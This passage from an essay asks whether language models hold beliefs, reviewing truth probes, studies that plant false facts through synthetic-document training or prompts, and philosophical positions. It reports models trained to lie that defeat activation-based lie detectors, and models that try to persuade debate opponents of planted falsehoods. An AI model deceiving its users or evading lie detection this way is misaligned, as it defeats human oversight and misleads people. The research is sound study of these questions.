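The probe receives only the recording, not the sentence. Each recording is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The simplest probes look for a single direction in that space along which true sentences differ from false ones.

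In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that such probes worked fairly well even on unfamiliar subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a version of Meta's LLaMA and got similar results, except on sentences with the word "not". Their probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on sentences about scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That is worse than guessing, though a probe that ignored "not" would score only about 18 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies. These got 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts right.

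The probes had evidently detected something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences, but many properties do. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, so the true ones are also easy to check online, and most people in Western countries accept them. A probe could score well by responding to either of these properties instead of truth.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

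The same two philosophers set out what a better probe should look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should usually mark truths as true. Otherwise the model's beliefs could not help explain its success.
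- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also stay the same when someone rewords the sentence.
- Uniformity: the state should take the same form whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
- Use: the model should use the state in working out what to write.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering the state and seeing what changes. If they pushed the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", a model that uses that state might start telling someone who is going out in the rain to take a newspaper. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something similar in 2023 and found that pushing a model's activity toward "true" made its answers more truthful. But a general test is difficult because a belief's effects depend on its holder's goals, and a liar needs accurate beliefs as much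 as an honest person does.

Uniformity is the least compelling of the four conditions as a requirement for belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein want it mainly because it would let researchers read a model's view on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A model that represented truth differently for geography and arithmetic would be harder to read, but it might still have beliefs about both.

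Later work suggests that the trouble with negation came partly from the models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance at scoring true sentences above false ones on any of the topics. In the larger and newer Llama-3.1-70B, they beat chance on five topics, and in the version trained to follow instructions they beat it on all six. These results show improvement, but beating chance doesn't show that the probes were reliable.

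Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes were creating the pattern rather than detecting it. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained new probes on its activity. These probes did little or no better than chance, whereas probes on the trained network separated true sentences from false ones perfectly.

An ordinary probe must place every sentence somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing methods and proposes a probe with more than two categories. The extra categories seem sensible, since someone who has never heard of Tripoli believes neither that it is in Libya nor that it isn't.

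### Planting a false belief

If a model is usually right, a state that tracks what it believes is hard to distinguish from one that tracks the truth. Researchers can tell them apart by training the model to accept a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, usually planting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

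They compared three methods. In the first, they put the claim in the most persuasive prompt they could find. In the second, they edited the network's weights directly, one short statement at a time. In the third, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply each model held the claim. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

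Direct editing worked badly throughout. Models that had received the persuasive prompt used the claim in their work but often abandoned it in the debate. Most of the models trained on documents kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. The exceptions involved claims that conflict with very basic knowledge. One model had learned from its documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It used the cube in physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find mistakes in a text that made the same claim, it identified the claim as a mistake. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, it is natural to say that this model is in between believing the claim and not believing it.

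Results from probes were similar but less clear. In models trained on documents, an ordinary truth probe usually scored the planted claim as true and the correct one as false. The scores therefore followed what the model had learned rather than the truth, as a measure of belief should. But the probe gave the same result for the prompted models, which often dropped the claim as soon as someone argued with them, so a probe can evidently score a claim as true when the model has no stable commitment to it.

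Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to tell planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge in a smaller model. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Its successes didn't prove that the model disbelieved those falsehoods, because the probe may have detected quirks in the invented documents, such as having more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

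Training a model separately for each falsehood is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim that appeared in a marked place in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

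To check whether the model was only playing along, Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activity into words and measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" showed up as it answered. In the original model, they showed up strongly when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, false claims in the marked place looked much like true ones. The belief was still shallow in another way. When a user asked the model if it was sure and then cited authorities against the claim, it abandoned the claim more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes the scores harder to trust. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

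Further training can also make internal signals harder to read. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning suggested they believed. Lie detectors generally worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie, but every detector that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. If a probe of internal activity detects no lie, that is therefore weak evidence that the model believes what it says.

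### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal a model's beliefs. Economists measure how strongly people believe things by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, so the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder used imaginary bets. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions.

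The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

Nine models answered 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at four different thresholds, with each threshold put in three ways. A threshold of one-third, for example, could take any of these forms:

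- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one-third.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

These come to the same thing for anyone who wants the best result on average.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For instance, they used the three reports of likelihood to predict all thirteen decisions. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were roughly 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains for the most capable models, and much lower for weaker ones. Describing each case with two numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

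In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a form of question, or in a domain, that they had not used to fit their statistical model. They assumed that the language model chooses according to this formula:

log-odds of acting = bias + sensitivity × (log-odds of belief − log-odds of threshold)

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient is sick is 0.6, the threshold for screening is one-third, and the model has no bias. Let its sensitivity be 2, chosen for illustration.

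1. The odds for a belief of 0.6 are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
2. The odds for a threshold of one-third are 0.5.
3. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, and 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.
4. Multiplying a logarithm by 2 is the same as squaring, so the odds that the model screens the patient are 3² = 9 to 1.
5. Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9.

With a sensitivity of 1, the probability would be only 0.75. A model with very high sensitivity would nearly always act when its belief was above the threshold and almost never when it was below. The stronger models came closer to this pattern, and predictions about them stayed accurate in unfamiliar domains and with unfamiliar types of question. The wording influenced weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one.

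When the best models were asked for a probability, the single number they gave improved on chance by over 90 per cent as much as an estimate based on all the other answers. So on these questions, a strong model's stated confidence fits its choices, unlike that of the woman who turned down the bet on rain.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim that they found a belief inside any network or that models form and revise beliefs the way people do. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They also prompted the model to reason in writing before each answer, so it may have worked out a new estimate from the same facts each time. Belief normally guides action together with what the believer wants, but for most of these decisions the prompt supplied a goal, such as a cost or a payoff.

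A sceptic could add that a simple medical calculator would pass the kidney test. It would combine the patient's age, weight and other risk factors into a probability, compare the result with a threshold and never contradict itself, but few people would say that it believes anything. Dennett's reply about the lectern applies here too. Anyone can predict the calculator from its formula, so talk of belief adds nothing. But nobody has a usable formula for what a language model will say about a patient, a game of Werewolf and a survey experiment. This is a good reply for an interpretationist, but someone who thinks belief requires more than predictable choices will need evidence that the model has something more.

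### Whether to call it belief

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different, he argued, from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Herrmann and Levinstein in effect accuse him of the redescription fallacy, since keeping track of the truth may be one way a model gets good at prediction.

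Shanahan was more open to using the word "belief" for a larger system that can check what it says against the world and change it accordingly. His warning therefore applies more to a model that only continues text than to one that searches the web, runs programs and corrects its answer when a program fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein also separate the network from the chatbot that people talk to. They think the network has representations because its states carry information, affect the output, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection. They say whether the chatbot has beliefs depends on whether its output is steady enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. The way models play games suggests that it may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence is decisive.

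Cappelen and Dever start from ChatGPT's everyday answers and think people can skip most of this. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They don't think mistakes count against a model's having a mind. Small children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that either group has no beliefs.

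They are right about mistakes, but the planted claims are a problem for the rest of the argument. In ordinary conversation, a model that has only read a persuasive prompt and a model trained on thousands of documents will both answer that cakes bake at 450 °F. An observer who relies on these answers would credit both with the same belief. The difference appears only when someone argues with the models, and it matters a good deal in deciding whether either one has the belief.

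In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend the more modest position that if something shows wide knowledge and coherence in a long conversation, people may credit it with beliefs until they find a reason not to. A failure on a particular task may not be such a reason. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, so this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues limit their proposal to states like belief and desire, which many philosophers think require relatively little, and are much more cautious about consciousness.

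Two of them, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, have separately examined what scientists mean when they report a model's degree of confidence. They argue that scientists usually mean these reports literally. They also think models plausibly have degrees of confidence, although the evidence is inconclusive, and they warn that current methods might measure them so badly that most of the reports are false. Smolin and Wilder checked the stated probabilities against other answers, so their results reduce this last worry for strong models.

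Chalmers avoids some of the dispute by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes. These are states that do much of what beliefs and desires do, whether or not they meet every further condition that philosophers set for human beliefs and desires, such as consciousness. Researchers can then ask what a system takes to be true and what it aims at without first agreeing on what "belief" means. Anyone who cares whether a model literally believes something will still want to know which further conditions matter.

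Some philosophers argue that models can't have beliefs because belief is subject to norms. The English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that beliefs aim at truth. Someone who believes a falsehood has gone wrong, even if the belief makes her happy, and she ought to give it up if the evidence is against it. The argument continues like this:

1. A state is a belief only if its holder ought to have it only when it is true, or at least well supported.
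2. Only something that can respond to such an "ought" is subject to it.
3. A language model can't respond to it, because training only makes some outputs more likely than others.
4. So a language model has no beliefs.

Much depends on what "respond" means. If it requires understanding that one could be mistaken, the argument is close to Davidson's and also excludes dogs. If it requires only giving up a state when the evidence turns against it, the chimpanzees did that when they discovered that the apple was a picture, and models sometimes do it in conversation. The model that learned the wrong temperature from 40,000 documents had also followed its evidence, in a way, because those documents were nearly all it had been given on the subject since its original training. A defender of the argument could say that the "ought" applies to the developers instead, as it applies to the publisher when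 an atlas contains an error. That is plausible for a model that only completes text, but less so for a system that can look something up, find that it was wrong and correct its own records.

### Agents that remember in English

Some systems do keep such records. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that these systems have beliefs on almost every theory. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident is a program built around a language model and works roughly like this:

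1. The program writes down what the resident observes, in English sentences, and adds them to a file.
2. The language model rates how important each memory is, and the program picks out those relevant to the present situation.
3. The model draws general conclusions from the memories, and the program saves these too.
4. The model writes a plan for the day, which the resident follows or revises as things happen.

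One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited the whole town, asked people what they would like to do there, and added their suggestions to her plans. An interpretationist would find it hard to explain her day without mentioning the party. A representationalist can open the file and find sentences that have content and help cause her actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

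The idea that sentences in a file could count as beliefs has a precedent in philosophy. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address. They argued that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

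The resident depends on her file even more than Otto depends on his notebook, because without it the network would keep nothing from one day to the next. But a sentence in the file affects what she does only because the network can read it. The network also supplies many assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as that guests need to know when a party starts. If these count as beliefs too, most of what the resident believes is in the weights and not in English.

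The sentences in the file are closer to what Dennett called opinions, which are sentences that someone has accepted as true. A resident's opinions could conflict with her other tendencies, as the nervous air passenger's do. Her file might include a statement that a neighbour is untrustworthy, while she keeps confiding in him because her network was trained on many polite conversations. Reading the file would then not be enough to find out what she believes.

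### The network, the conversation and the character

In Smallville, the believer is most naturally the whole program, including the file. The believer is less obvious with an ordinary chatbot, because the same trained network takes part in millions of conversations at once. One user may get the answer that a job offer sounds good, while another, who described the job differently, gets the answer that it sounds bad. If the network is the believer, it seems to contradict itself constantly. If each conversation has its own believer, an enormous number of believers come and go every day.

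Smolin and Wilder had two models reason in writing about each case five separate times, without committing to a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision. So a network tends to start separate conversations with similar views, which can diverge as the conversations go on.

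Some beliefs may belong to the network and others to a single conversation. If a network believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, every conversation starts with that belief. A suspicion about a player in Werewolf exists only in a conversation where the model has read that game's transcript and reasoned about it. Two conversations that reach opposite suspicions are like two jurors who disagree after hearing the same evidence.

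Another candidate is the character that a model plays. A model asked to play Charles Darwin will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether anything inside the model changes to match what the character says. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and gave it false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. They used a probe to measure how far each way of producing a character moved the model's internal signal for such statements toward "true".

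Prompting the model to play a character was very effective at changing what it said, but moved the signal only a little. Training on 300 answers in the character's voice did not move the signal much either. Deeper character training, which also taught the model to describe itself as the character, moved it somewhat more. Sturgeon and colleagues compared these models with one that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

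| Training | Shift toward "true" (1 = the whole distance from a typical falsehood to a typical truth) | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its shift of 0.28 is for false statements that deny atrocities or praise the people who committed them, rather than statements about a historical character's beliefs. Still, the table shows that a model that defends its claims more often doesn't always have a larger shift in its internal signal. The deeply trained characters defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, although their signal had moved less than half as far. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that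 the probe may respond to something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts changed how the probe classified most claims, whereas the prompts that set up a character had little effect. The experiments differed in other ways too, but one explanation is that telling a model something is true affects it differently from telling it to speak as someone who believes it. An actor who plays Darwin doesn't start believing in the aether, though he might if a physicist he trusted told him it was real.

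Chalmers makes a related distinction between a model that plays a role and one that has realised it, taking on the character's outlook as its own. On this evidence, a prompt to be Darwin doesn't make a model believe in the aether. The deeply trained model is a harder case because it defends such claims most of the time and usually reasons from them, yet training moved its internal signal only about an eighth of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth. A dispositionalist could say that it partly believes in the aether, while a representationalist who trusts the probe could say that training changed how it argues much more than what it believes.
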